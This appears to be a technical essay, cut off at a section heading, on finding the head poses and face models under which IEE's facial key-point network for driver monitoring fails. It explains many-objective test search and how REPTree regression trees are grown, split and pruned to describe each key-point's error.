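# Regression trees for finding the image conditions under which a vision network fails

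## Background: a network with many outputs and an error for each

Key-point detection is the task of finding named positions in an image, such as the corners of a mouth or the edge of an eyelid. Most of it is now done with deep neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Engineers usually judge such a network by its average error over all the points it returns. A network with a low average error can still misplace one particular point whenever, say, the driver in the picture nods and tilts the head at once. If a safety system relies on that point, the low average is not much help. One way to find such conditions is to record how each test image was produced and then fit a separate regression tree, a simple statistical model made of yes-or-no questions, to each point's error.

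This matters most in cars at present. Since 7 July 2026 every new passenger car and van in the EU must have a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require the warning at 50 km/h or more, once the driver has looked for 3.5 seconds into a zone roughly more than 30 degrees below eye level. The system uses a camera in the cabin to track the driver's gaze and head position.

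One way to judge attention from a picture of a face is to locate key-points on it. Scribano, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Latency Embedded Driver Monitoring System with a Multi-Task Neural Network*, describe a system that locates 98 of them. They note that the height of an eye divided by its width shows how far it is open, and that a program can compute this ratio from the points around the eye (their own network estimates the opening directly, to save time). The ratio uses only a few points, so misplacing one of them makes it wrong even if the network places all the others accurately. *Blinking Beyond EAR* (2025), which tests a different measure of eyelid opening on synthetic videos, traces that measure's errors mainly to slightly misplaced eyelid points and rough depth estimates. The errors grew when the head was at an extreme vertical angle to the camera, which is a problem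 for a technology that has to detect when people look down.

### The network under test

The central case comes from the University of Luxembourg and IEE, which supplies sensing systems to the car industry. In *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested a network that IEE was developing for gaze detection. IEE wants the finished system to warn a driver who has stopped watching the road, or to take control of the car. The network takes a 256 by 256 pixel image and returns the positions of 27 facial key-points. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (2022) describes such a set of 27 for a related IEE network. The points outline the ridge of the nose, the nose, the eyes, the brows and the mouth, with four points for the mouth.

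The network has a "stacked hourglass" design. It shrinks the image through a series of layers to take in the whole face at once, then expands it again to recover fine positions, and it does this twice. Networks of this kind commonly output heatmaps. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the network produces one map for each key-point, each pixel's value represents how likely the point is to be there, and a last step picks the pixel with the highest value. IEE trained its network with the adaptive wing loss, a scoring function from *Adaptive Wing Loss for Robust Face Alignment via Heatmap Regression* (2019), designed to avoid the blurred maps that ordinary squared error tends to produce.

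Because each key-point has its own map, one can fail independently of the others. The error can also be large, because the last step looks only for the highest pixel. If a false peak on the wrong part of the face is even slightly higher than the true one, the prediction moves the whole distance between them.

IEE trained the network on 18,120 simulated images. Its mean error on a separate set of 2,738 simulated images was 0.018, below the 0.05 level at which IEE considers errors critical.

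### What the average leaves out

The unit behind these figures is the normalised error. For key-point $i$ in image $t$, let $p_{t,i}$ be the true position and $\hat{p}_{t,i}$ the predicted one, and let $h_t$ and $w_t$ be the height and width of the face. Then

$$NE_{t,i} = \frac{\lVert \hat{p}_{t,i} - p_{t,i} \rVert}{\max(h_t, w_t)}$$

that is, the distance between the two positions as a fraction of the size of the face. The division makes large and small faces comparable. On a face 200 pixels high, an error of 0.05 is 10 pixels and an error of 0.018 is a little under 4.

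Some key-points have no true position in a given image. When a head turns 90 degrees to the right, the right eye is out of the camera's view and there is nothing to compare a prediction with. The mean for an image therefore runs only over the set $V(t)$ of visible key-points:

$$NME_t = \frac{1}{|V(t)|} \sum_{i \in V(t)} NE_{t,i}$$

In a hypothetical image, all 27 points are visible. Twenty-six have an error of 0.015, and the last, a corner of the mouth, has an error of 0.4. The mean error is (26 × 0.015 + 0.4) / 27, or about 0.029. This is below 0.05, even though the corner of the mouth is 80 pixels from its correct position on the 200-pixel face. A mean of 0.05 over 27 points corresponds to a total error of 1.35, so one point could be off by the full height of the face and the image would still pass if the other errors averaged 0.013.

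The figure of 0.018 is also an average over the test images. Suppose the mouth corner is off by 0.4 in one image out of a hundred and has its usual error in the rest. The overall mean then rises by less than 0.0002, too little for anyone to notice.

Ul Haq and colleagues apply the threshold to each key-point separately, counting a severe misprediction whenever $NE_{t,i} \geq 0.05$. They take this value from IEE's application, not from theory, and explain that a *mean* error above 0.05 is critical for IEE. Applying it to single key-points is stricter, because an image whose mean error exceeds 0.05 must have at least one key-point above 0.05, but an image can have such a key-point without its mean exceeding 0.05. They also tried other small thresholds, which hardly changed the overall trends in their results.

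Averaging is still normal elsewhere. Scribano and colleagues score their 98 points with a single mean. *Mitigating Knowledge Discrepancies among Multiple Datasets for Task-agnostic Unified Face Alignment* (2025) uses three standard measures, including the "failure rate", which is the share of images whose *mean* error exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the invented image above would count as a success despite its bad mouth corner. Even the 2022 paper on the related IEE network accepts an image if its average error is below 4 pixels.

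(Figures from different papers are hard to compare in any case, because the divisor varies. Scribano and colleagues divide by the distance between the eyes, which is shorter than the face and gives larger numbers for the same miss. That distance also shrinks in the picture as the head turns, by about 13% at 30 degrees, so the divisor itself would tie the error to head posture.)

Luo and Liu, who work on mathematical guarantees that small changes to an image will not disrupt a key-point network, argue that checking each point separately ignores how the points act together in the task they serve, and is often too conservative. They prefer a joint condition on the errors of all the points. This seems right for a task such as working out the pose of an aircraft from its outline, since several small errors may cancel or add up. But their joint condition is a set of limits on the whole list of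 errors, not an average, and engineers can write it so that no single point has a large error. IEE also has practical reasons to know which point is at fault, because engineers can concentrate further training on that point or build the gaze system to rely on other points where it has a choice.

### Four variables and a simulator

Describing when a point goes wrong requires a description of each image. Ul Haq and colleagues use four image characteristics. Three are head angles: roll (a tilt towards one shoulder), pitch (a nod up or down) and yaw (a turn to the left or right). By the usual convention, described in *Mathematical Foundation and Corrections for Full Range Head Pose Estimation* (2024), all three are zero when the face looks straight ahead. They limit each angle to between -30 and +30 degrees, to stay within realistic head positions for drivers.

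The fourth characteristic is the face model, which is the 3D face used to make the picture. IEE prepared a stock of 3D faces that vary in skin colour and in the shape and size of the face, nose and mouth, and the study uses ten of them. Each has an identity number, called the "model ID" or model identity. "Model" here means a 3D face, not the neural network. Number 9, for example, is a broad face with brown skin, an aquiline nose and an uneven mouth. The numbers are only labels, so their order and size have no meaning. Because skin, nose and mouth all change together when the number changes, one cannot tell from the number alone which of them caused an error.

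The images come from a simulator that IEE built in-house, as Ul Haq notes in *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems* (2022). The simulator uses MakeHuman, a tool for making 3D human figures, and Blender, a 3D graphics program. Each 3D face is a mesh of connected nodes covered with a skin texture. Engineers mark by hand the nodes on each face that correspond to the key-points. The software can then compute where those nodes land in any picture of the face, so every image comes with its true key-point positions. With real photographs, someone would have to mark the key-points in each image by hand.

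One image takes only about six seconds on a desktop computer, largely because the faces are ready in advance. Trying every combination of the three angles in one-degree steps for all ten faces would still take about 2.3 million images and more than five months of computing, so the study uses a search algorithm to pick the images.

The simulator has other settings, such as light and camera position, but the study varies only these four characteristics. Anything else that affects the network can appear in the results only through them.

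### A severe misprediction is not always a fault to correct

Shadows are the main example. The calculation leaves out key-points that the head itself hides from the camera, but it includes those in deep shadow. The simulator still reports where a shadowed key-point is, and the network still has to predict it, although the pixels there may contain almost no information about its position. Ul Haq and colleagues regard many of the severe mispredictions they produced as unavoidable for this reason. They think more training will not fix these errors, but the system around the network could compensate by detecting shadowed areas and relying on points elsewhere. Under the EU rules on distraction warnings, the European Commission similarly accepts that a system may work poorly for a time because too few facial features are detectable, provided the driver is informed of the limitation.

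Ul Haq and colleagues say "many" mispredictions are unavoidable but don't give a number. Some caution about this claim seems right, because a person who cannot see the corner of a mouth can still guess its position from the nose and the other corner, and a well-trained network should probably manage something similar. A modest error caused by a shadow may be harder to avoid than an error of 0.4.

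Other severe mispredictions can be fixed. The training images may have shown a point too rarely, in which case more images of it should help. Or the network may be right and the recorded "true" position wrong. At IEE, engineers investigating the test results found that the skin texture and the mesh of the 3D faces were misaligned, which made the recorded key-point positions inaccurate, so the simulator needed repair. A large error alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, so somebody has to look at the images.

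### What the regression tree is for

A regression tree predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the pitch below 18 degrees?" and, if not, "Is the roll below -22 degrees?" Each question divides the images into two groups, and an algorithm picks the questions so that images with similar errors end up together. The final groups are called leaves, and the prediction for each leaf is the mean error of its images. The answers leading to a leaf form a rule such as "if pitch is at least 18 and roll is below -22, expect an error of about 0.3" (the figures are invented). Ul Haq and colleagues fit one tree for each of the 27 key-points to predict its normalised error from roll, pitch, yaw and face model. They chose trees because engineers can read them. The method needs only the characteristics of each image and the resulting errors, so a company can also use it on a network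 that it bought from a supplier and cannot inspect.

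## Producing the images and errors the tree learns from

A regression tree can only find failures that occur in its data, and random images contain few of them. IEE's network is accurate on average, so most key-points will be nearly right in most images. Suppose the network badly misplaces a corner of the mouth on only one of the ten faces, and only when pitch is above 18 degrees and roll is below -22. If each angle is uniformly distributed between -30 and +30, these conditions hold in 1/10 × 12/60 × 8/60 of images, or about one in 375. Ul Haq and colleagues fitted their trees to 3,854 images and required at least 40 images in each leaf. A random sample of that size would contain about ten such failures. The tree could not give them a leaf of their own, so it would average their large errors with the small errors of other images.

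Ul Haq and colleagues therefore use a search algorithm that picks the characteristics of new images based on the errors on earlier ones.

### The loop

The search begins with 27 random combinations of roll, pitch, yaw and face model. For each combination, the simulator renders the face and outputs the true key-point positions, the network predicts the positions from the image alone, and a program computes the normalised error of every visible key-point. The algorithm then selects the most promising combinations as parents and makes new ones by crossover, which mixes the values of two parents, and mutation, which changes a value at random. The new combinations go through the same steps. The search ends when time runs out or when every key-point has been severely mispredicted at least once.

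For the mixing, the study uses "simulated binary crossover". In its standard form, two parents with yaw angles $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce two children

$$c_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1+\beta)x_1 + (1-\beta)x_2\right], \qquad c_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\beta)x_1 + (1+\beta)x_2\right]$$

where $\beta$ is a random number that tends to be close to 1. Parents at 10 and 20 degrees with $\beta = 1.1$ give children at 9.5 and 20.5. A setting known as the distribution index controls how close $\beta$ stays to 1, so a high index keeps children near their parents. (This suits angles better than face numbers, which are only labels.)

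Each run outputs a small test suite with at most one image per key-point. The trees learn from far more images, because the search also computes the errors for all the other images it tries, including harmless ones. The 3,854 images came from five two-hour runs, which Ul Haq and colleagues chose to imitate an engineer leaving the program on overnight. Each run averaged about 770 images, or about 28 rounds of 27 images.

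### One objective for each key-point

Searching for images that maximize the mean error would hide the failures that IEE cares about. A separate search for each key-point would split the two hours among 27 searches, leaving under four and a half minutes for each, enough for about 44 images at six seconds per image. Some key-points may also be impossible to push over the threshold, and the time spent on them would be wasted.

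Ul Haq and colleagues instead run one search with 27 objectives. Objective $i$ is to find at least one image $t$ with $NE_{t,i} \geq 0.05$. One image can meet several objectives at once, and the search can focus on the objectives not yet met.

Having so many objectives is a problem for older algorithms such as NSGA-II, a popular evolutionary method for balancing two or three goals. NSGA-II favors images that "dominate" others, meaning that their error is at least as large on every key-point and larger on at least one. With 27 key-points, this almost never happens. If the errors were independent, the chance that one of two random images dominates the other would be $2 \times (1/2)^{27}$, or about one in 67 million. Real errors tend to rise together, so the true chance must be higher, but *AIM* (2024), a paper on security testing, also describes NSGA-II as ineffective with this many objectives.

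MOSA, the Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm, avoids the problem. *AIM* explains that it looks for a set of tests that each satisfy one objective, rather than a single test that does fairly well on all of them. It was designed to test conventional software, where each objective might be to execute one branch of a program. According to *Many Independent Objective (MIO) Algorithm for Test Suite Generation* (2019), MOSA gives the top rank to the best candidate for each unmet objective, whether or not another candidate dominates it. An image with an error of 0.048 on one eyelid point and almost none elsewhere can survive as a parent because it is the closest so far to making that point fail.

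When an image crosses an objective's threshold, MOSA removes that objective from the ranking and stores the image in an archive so that the search cannot lose it later.

This is a sensible way to build a test suite, but it is less suited to training a regression tree. Locating the boundaries of a failure region requires many failures of the same key-point, along with near misses. Once MOSA has made a mouth corner fail, it stops searching for more failures of that point. Further failures arise only as a by-product of pursuing other points, though this may be fairly common, since an awkward head posture probably disturbs several points at once. Pooling five runs also helps, because each run starts again with all 27 objectives.

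The study compares MOSA with three related algorithms, FITEST, MOSA+ and FITEST+. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) introduced FITEST, which works like MOSA but saves effort by reducing the number of candidates as it meets objectives, whereas MOSA always keeps 27. MOSA+ and FITEST+ change only the crossover. They raise its distribution index when the parents have large errors on key-points that have not yet failed, which keeps the children close to the parents.

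Software testers now often use a later extension, DynaMOSA, which *Search-based Hyperparameter Tuning for Python Unit Test Generation* (2025) calls state of the art. It pursues only the objectives that the search can currently reach. For instance, it ignores a branch of code until the search has reached the branch that contains it. Key-points are not nested like this, so DynaMOSA's main advantage probably doesn't apply to them.

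### How much better than random?

Ul Haq and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times, for two hours each time, and measured the share of key-points that were severely mispredicted at least once in the resulting test suite. The many-objective searches averaged more than 93%, or at least 25 of the 27 key-points, while random search averaged 41%, or about 11. MOSA, MOSA+ and FITEST+ each found severe mispredictions for all 27 in at least one run.

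MOSA did significantly better than FITEST, with an effect size of 0.84, meaning that a randomly chosen MOSA run has an 84% chance of beating a randomly chosen FITEST run, counting ties as half. MOSA+ beat FITEST+ by a similar margin (0.86). Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that shrinking the population keeps the search from exploring enough. The altered crossover made no significant difference to either algorithm, but the team chose MOSA+ to produce the data for the trees.

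The 93% measures how well the search works, not how often the network fails. A key-point counts if the search finds a single bad image in two hours, and some of those images will show the point in deep shadow.

The random baseline also seems weaker than it needed to be. Ul Haq and colleagues describe it as drawing a new batch of 27 images in each round and keeping the best batch, while MOSA's archive collects the best images from all rounds. A random search with its own archive could only have done better than 41%, perhaps much better. The guided searches would probably still have done better than random search, but the comparison doesn't show by how much. For fitting trees, a more useful figure would be the share of severe errors among all the images each method rendered, which they do not report.

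They also compared the algorithms by the largest error that each suite produced on each key-point. MOSA and FITEST did not differ significantly on this measure, because FITEST produced larger errors on some points even though it made fewer points fail.

### Key-point 7 and the mouth

Before anyone fitted a tree, the results already showed that five key-points had especially large errors under every many-objective algorithm. These were number 7 and numbers 24 to 27, the four points of the mouth. With MOSA+, the worst error on key-point 26 averaged about 0.8 over the runs, or 160 pixels on a face 200 pixels high.

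The mouth points are visible in more than 92% of the training images, so the network had plenty of examples. Ul Haq and colleagues instead blame the variety of mouths. Mouths differ between the 3D faces more than other features do, and they open and close, so these points move even when the head is still. They suggest training more on points whose positions vary a lot.

Key-point 7 was visible in only 79% of the training images. Key-point 9, its counterpart on the other side of the face, was visible in 84% and was not among the worst five. Ul Haq and colleagues take this as a sign that nobody had checked whether the training set covered each point well enough, and they recommend checking.

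That advice is sound, but the evidence for the explanation is weak. Five per cent of 18,120 training images is about 900, and the network still had more than 14,000 examples of key-point 7. Another 900 would probably not turn one of the worst points into an ordinary one. Some other asymmetry, such as light falling from one side, could also explain the difference between the two points. Adding images of key-point 7, retraining the network and repeating the search would have tested the explanation directly.

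### Letting the tree steer the search

In this design, the search finishes before the first tree is built. The Luxembourg group and IEE had earlier tried combining search and trees in a study of a different system. Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested an automated emergency brake in a traffic simulator. They varied nine characteristics of a scene, including the shape of the road, the fog, the speed of the car, and the position and speed of a pedestrian. A scenario counted as critical if the system detected the pedestrian with reasonable certainty and the car still hit them at more than 30 km/h. Each simulation took 1.2 minutes on average, so it was important not to waste them.

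Their algorithm, NSGAII-DT, first runs NSGA-II for five generations over the whole space (NSGA-II can handle this search because it has only three objectives). It then fits a tree to separate critical from non-critical scenarios. This is a classification tree, which predicts a category, whereas a regression tree predicts a number. Every leaf in which more than half the scenarios are critical becomes a "critical region". The algorithm runs NSGA-II for another five generations inside each of these regions, fits a new tree to all the scenarios so far, and repeats the process. It skips regions where at least 95% of scenarios are critical, since there is little left to learn.

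One early tree was built from 1,200 scenarios, 21% of them critical. In one of its leaves, 69% of the 230 scenarios were critical. Three conditions defined this leaf: the road curved with a radius of 10 to 40 metres, the pedestrian moved at 7.2 km/h or more, and the pedestrian's direction was below 218.6 degrees. A later tree was built from 3,367 scenarios, 42% of them critical. The share had doubled because the search focused on the regions the tree identified as critical, so the percentages in the leaves no longer estimate how often such accidents would happen on a road.

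Over 15 runs of 24 hours, the tree-guided search found 731 distinct critical scenarios and plain NSGA-II found 411. The critical regions shrank from an average of 17.2% of the input space in the first trees to 3.5% in the last, and the share of critical scenarios that the trees classified correctly rose from 50% to 89%. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues measured the trees' accuracy on the same scenarios they had used to grow them, because they wanted the trees for guidance and description, not prediction. The 89% is therefore weak evidence of how well the rules would work on new scenarios.

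The regions also helped with debugging. In early results, curved roads did not appear as critical, which surprised the researchers. They traced this to a fault in the brake sensor's output, which had caused some collisions to be labeled "non-critical".

Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, repeated the comparison on an automated parking system. The tree-guided search again found more critical scenarios, 1,733 against 639. But by the end of the runs it no longer led on a standard measure of solution quality, and it had almost no lead on how evenly the solutions were spread. They also doubt the value of counting failures, because two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in even one input. Moving a pedestrian slightly to the left could therefore cause the same failure to be counted twice.

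A tree may not be the best guide for the search. Each split tests one variable, so the tree's regions are boxes, and a box around a slanted or curved failure region includes a lot of space without failures. In *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, Sorokin and Kerscher (2024) replaced the tree with a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. On a parking system with three input variables, it found an average of 93 distinct failures per run, against 69 with the tree and 28 with random search. They counted more strictly, treating failures as distinct only if their outcomes fell in different cells of a grid. However, a curved boundary can't be read as a rule. An engineer who wants both an effective search and readable rules could steer the search with a support vector machine, then fit a tree to the results.

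### Data for rules instead of data for failures

Finding many failures and learning accurate rules are different goals. If nearly all the data come from deep inside a failure region, the tree has little evidence of where the region ends. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) therefore judges test generation methods by the accuracy of the resulting rules. It mainly studies "spurious" failures, which happen because a test is unreasonable. One of its rules describes an autopilot that fails to climb when the pilot points the nose down and leaves the throttle almost closed.

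They compare two strategies, both of which use half the test budget on an initial set of tests. The learner-guided strategy then uses a model to sample near the border between passing and failing. One version fits a regression tree to a score that is positive for a pass and negative for a failure, and picks the two leaves whose predictions are closest to zero, one on each side. It draws new tests within 5% of the thresholds on the paths to those leaves, so for a threshold of 10, the next test has a value between 9.5 and 10.5. Another version uses logistic regression, which fits a straight border. For a key-point, the score could be 0.05 minus the normalised error, and the sampling would concentrate on images where the tree predicts an error close to 0.05.

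The surrogate-assisted strategy saves time by using a surrogate, a fast model that predicts a test's score, to avoid running every test. If the surrogate predicts 8 and its typical error is 2, the true score is probably between 6 and 10, so the algorithm records a pass without running the system. If it predicts -1, the range from -3 to 1 includes both passing and failing scores, so the algorithm runs the test and retrains the surrogate on the result. Jodat and colleagues train seven types of surrogate at once and use the one with the lowest current error.

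They tried the methods on 16 requirements, 15 for aircraft and control software from Lockheed Martin and one for a system that manages network traffic. A rule learner then turned each data set into rules, which they checked on separate random tests. The rules from surrogate-assisted data were right 83% of the time on average, the highest of the four methods.

| Method of generating tests | Share of predicted failures that were real | Share of real failures predicted | Requirements with significantly better accuracy than random |
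| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate-assisted | 72% | 88% | 14 of 16 |
| Guided by regression tree | 64% | 85% | 9 of 16 |
| Guided by logistic regression | 62% | 87% | 7 of 16 |
| Random | 57% | 83% | – |

These differences are much smaller than one would expect from the counts of failures in other studies. Rules learned from random tests already caught 83% of failures, and the better methods mostly reduced false alarms. Even with the best method, more than a quarter of the predicted failures were not failures. However, Jodat and colleagues confirmed 47 of the autopilot rules against the aircraft's handbook, and could not have obtained any of them from the initial tests alone.

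None of the 16 cases involves a vision network, and the advantage of surrogates might be smaller for IEE because one face takes six seconds, while one test of the network traffic system takes about four and a half minutes. Each image also has up to 27 key-point errors, so the algorithm could skip an image only if the surrogates were confident about all of them. Otherwise, it would have to fill in the labels for some key-points and render the image for the others. Sampling near the border is similarly difficult because each key-point has its own border.

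Most recent work still generates tests first and then learns rules from them. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) trains several kinds of model on generated tests of systems that combine software with physical machinery, including the M5 model tree, which has a small regression formula in each leaf instead of a single mean. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes a method by Goss and Akbaş that first explores the whole space and then concentrates on the areas around failures, which seems a good compromise for a tree that needs both. *ProbeLLM* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. A search generates test questions, and the program then groups the failures by numerical summaries of their content and derives a readable description of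 each group. In the 2022 paper on the related IEE network, the search instead looks for simulated images that resemble known failures on real images.

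## How the tree is grown

After the search, each key-point has a table in which each row gives one image's roll, pitch, yaw, face model and normalised error. Ul Haq and colleagues fit one tree to each of the 27 tables. Images in which the head hides a key-point can't contribute to that key-point's tree.

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) traces the basic method to AID, a program from 1963, and lists CART, from 1984, among the most popular later versions. These programs find the single question that best separates large errors from small ones, then repeat the search within each new group.

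### Choosing a question

"Best" has an exact meaning here. For a group $S$ of images with errors $y_t$ and mean error $\bar{y}_S$, let

$$SS(S) = \sum_{t \in S} (y_t - \bar{y}_S)^2$$

be the sum of squared deviations from the mean. It is zero if all the errors are equal and grows as they spread out. A question divides $S$ into a left group $L$ and a right group $R$, and the program picks the variable and threshold that make $SS(L) + SS(R)$ as small as possible. Kouarfate, Dion and colleagues (2026), in *QUBO-Based Calibration for Regression Trees*, give the criterion in this form. Each leaf predicts its mean because no other single number has a smaller sum of squared differences from the errors in the leaf.

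Take six invented images with pitch 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 degrees and errors 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. The mean error is 0.19 and the sum of squares is 0.1588. There are five places to cut:

| Cut at pitch | Mean error below | Mean error above | Remaining sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 | 0.020 | 0.224 | 0.1241 |
| 12.5 | 0.025 | 0.273 | 0.0771 |
| 17.5 | 0.030 | 0.350 | 0.0052 |
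| 22.5 | 0.098 | 0.375 | 0.0561 |
| 27.5 | 0.148 | 0.400 | 0.1059 |

The cut at 17.5 is by far the best. The cut at 12.5 is much worse because it groups the image with error 0.04 with the three high-error images. With real data, the program also tries every threshold on roll and yaw, as well as splits on the face model, and keeps the best split overall. It can use pitch again further down the tree, so a rule can have both a lower and an upper limit on the same angle.

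Any threshold between 15 and 20 would divide these six images the same way, and 17.5 is the midpoint. A threshold printed to two decimals is therefore less precise than it looks, because it depends on which two images happened to lie on either side of the gap.

The amount that a cut removes from the sum of squares can also be written as

$$SS(S) - SS(L) - SS(R) = \frac{n_L\, n_R}{n_L + n_R}\,(\bar{y}_L - \bar{y}_R)^2$$

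where $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of images on each side. For the cut at 17.5 this is 1.5 × 0.32², or 0.1536. The formula makes it clear that small groups start at a disadvantage. Suppose that 40 of the 3,854 images have errors 0.30 higher than the rest. Separating them removes about as much as dividing all the images into two equal halves whose means differ by only 0.06. A rare but severe failure can lose the first few rounds to a mild trend and only appear lower in the tree, if at all.

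The computation is fast, because a group's sum of squares equals $\sum y_t^2 - (\sum y_t)^2/n$. The program sorts the images by pitch, moves them one at a time from the right group to the left, and updates the running totals $\sum y_t$ and $\sum y_t^2$ for each group.

### Ten faces without an order

Face numbers are only labels, so a threshold such as 6.5 would put faces 1 to 6 together for no good reason.

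A tree can either have a separate branch for each of the ten faces or divide the faces into two sets. There are $2^9 - 1 = 511$ ways to divide ten faces into two sets, and each additional face roughly doubles the number. The program avoids checking them all by ranking the faces by mean error and considering only the nine ways to cut that ranking in two, which always include the best of the 511 divisions. Kouarfate and colleagues credit this shortcut to Fisher (1958) and to the inventors of CART.

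To see why, suppose the best division has one group with a mean error of 0.03 and another with a mean of 0.15. Each face adds less to the sum of squares if it is in the group whose mean is closer to its own. Faces with means below 0.09 therefore belong in the first group and those above 0.09 in the second, so the division is a cut in the ranking by mean error.

Ul Haq and colleagues used REPTree, a program in the free machine-learning collection Weka. It uses many-way splits, according to the source code quoted in *Weka开发* (2009), a Chinese programmer's walk-through. The rules in the study are consistent with this, since they name one face at a time, as in "face model = 9". Such rules are easy to read, but splitting this way leaves fewer images in each branch. If faces 3 and 9 both cause trouble above the same pitch, the tree has to find that threshold twice, each time with about a tenth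 of the images, and will probably get two slightly different values. A two-way split could have kept the two faces together and found the threshold once.

### When REPTree stops

The 27 trees follow the ordinary regression criterion, although Ul Haq and colleagues loosely describe REPTree as using "information gain". Information gain can't be the criterion here because it measures how much a question reduces uncertainty about a category, and a normalised error is a number. Weka's *Class REPTree* gives the criterion as "information gain/variance", and the quoted code uses variance whenever the target is numeric. The "variance" in the code is the sum of squares described above, before any division by the number of images.

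A tree that kept splitting would end with a leaf for nearly every image. After preliminary experiments, Ul Haq and colleagues set the minimum leaf size to 40 images as a compromise between accuracy and readability. They left the other settings at Weka's defaults. REPTree therefore stops splitting a group if it has fewer than 80 images, or if the variance of its errors is below 0.1% of the variance in the data used to grow the tree. It does not limit the tree's depth. The finished trees average about 26 nodes, counting both questions and leaves.

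The quoted code applies the minimum of 40 images only after it has picked the best question, which it does without regard to group size. If fewer than two of the resulting groups have at least 40 images, it turns the whole group into a leaf instead of trying the next best question. Suppose that a group of 300 images contains 30 on which the network does terribly, and that the best cut separates exactly those 30. REPTree then predicts one mean for all 300, although a slightly different cut with 45 images on one side would have met the minimum. A small, severe failure region can therefore go unnoticed and also prevent other splits of the group that contains it.

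The check is too lenient for splits on the face model, because only two of the ten branches need 40 images. The other eight can have fewer, or even none. The setting therefore doesn't guarantee that every rule is based on at least 40 images, so engineers should look at the number of images in each leaf before relying on its rule.

### Pruning

Some splits fit chance patterns in the data, so REPTree tests them on images that it did not use to grow the tree. Pentaho's *REPTree*, a guide to the program's options, explains that one "fold" of the data is used for pruning and the rest for growing. The default is three folds, so REPTree uses about 2,569 of the 3,854 images to grow the tree and 1,285 to prune it. Both numbers are smaller for key-points that the head sometimes hides. Because only two thirds of the images grow the tree, a failure region needs roughly 60 images in the full data set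 to have 40 in the growing set.

The program works from the bottom of the tree upwards. At each question, it compares the squared prediction errors on the held-out images with and without the branches below. Suppose that a question divides a group with mean error 0.06 into leaves with means 0.04 and 0.08. Two held-out images with errors 0.05 and 0.07 land in the 0.04 leaf, and two with errors 0.05 and 0.06 land in the other. The squared errors of the two leaves add up to 0.0023. Predicting 0.06 for all four images would give a total of 0.0003. The question makes the predictions worse, so the program removes it. Weka's *Class REPTree.Tree* confirms that the comparison uses squared errors when the target is a number and counts misclassified cases when it is a category.

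After pruning, the program adds the held-out images to the remaining groups and updates their means, a step called "backfitting". The final tree's predictions therefore use all the images, but its thresholds are based on only two thirds of them.

This kind of pruning works best when the held-out images are independent of the images used to grow the tree. Here both come from the same search runs, and crossover often produces images close to their parents. A held-out image may therefore closely resemble one used to grow the tree, and a split that fits one by chance will usually fit the other too. I expect REPTree to prune less than it should on such data.

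### The size of the error, or only whether it is severe

Ul Haq and colleagues could also have predicted only whether the error reaches 0.05, using a classification tree as Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did. Information gain would then be the right criterion. In the six-image example, three images are severe and three are not, so the uncertainty is one bit. The cut at 17.5 removes all of it, and the cut at 12.5 removes 0.46 bits.

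Predicting the size of the error keeps information that is mostly lost if errors are only classified as above or below 0.05. That classification would group an error of 0.051 with one of 0.8 but separate it from one of 0.049. IEE also chose the 0.05 threshold, and a tree fitted to the size of the error doesn't need refitting if IEE changes it.

Because the deviations are squared, the largest errors have the most influence on where the tree cuts. For groups of equal size, a cut that separates errors of 0.3 from errors of 0.7 reduces the squared deviations 100 times as much as a cut that separates 0.03 from 0.07. Yet only the second cut separates acceptable predictions from severe ones, since an error of 0.3 is already far too large for gaze detection. Fitting the tree to the logarithm of the error would give the two cuts equal weight, because the ratio between the errors is the same in both.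 Using a pass-or-fail score of 0.05 minus the error would not change the tree's cuts, because every deviation from the mean would keep its size.

The mean error in a leaf can also be misleading. If nine images have an error of 0.02 and one has 0.40, the mean is 0.058 and the leaf looks severe, although 90% of its images are fine. A leaf with six images at 0.02 and four at 0.06 has a mean of 0.036 and looks safe, although 40% of its images are severe mispredictions. Predicting the size of the error still seems the better default for IEE, whose worst errors are many times the threshold, but each leaf should also list its share of severe mispredictions, which can be computed from the existing data.

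### One tree for each key-point, or one for all

An engineer has some 700 nodes to read in 27 trees of about 26 nodes each. A single tree could predict all 27 errors by adding up the sums of squares for all the key-points and choosing the question that reduces the total most. Each leaf would hold 27 means. This tree would be good at showing conditions that disturb many points together, such as a head posture that puts half the face in shadow.

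A single tree for all 27 key-points has to compromise on its splits. If the best threshold is 18 degrees for the mouth and 25 degrees for an eyelid, the tree might split somewhere in between, or it might use the mouth's threshold because the mouth's errors are much larger and the criterion squares them. Dividing each key-point's errors by their standard deviation would stop the mouth from dominating, but it would give a point that never fails as much influence as one that fails badly. Hidden key-points are also a problem, because many images would be missing some of their 27 errors.

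The shortcut for dividing the faces into two sets also fails, because each face now has 27 mean errors and there is no single ranking. Kouarfate and colleagues note that programs usually rank the categories by some summary of the means, which does not guarantee the best division. This hardly matters for ten faces, because a computer can check all 511 divisions, but 30 faces would have more than 500 million. Kouarfate and colleagues propose treating the choice as a standard optimisation problem over yes-or-no variables, but so far they have worked this out only for trees with one output, where the ranking already gives the best answer.

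IEE wants to know which key-point fails and when, so separate trees suit its needs better. A reasonable compromise would be to grow a joint tree for points that probably fail together, such as the four mouth points.

### Slanted boundaries become staircases

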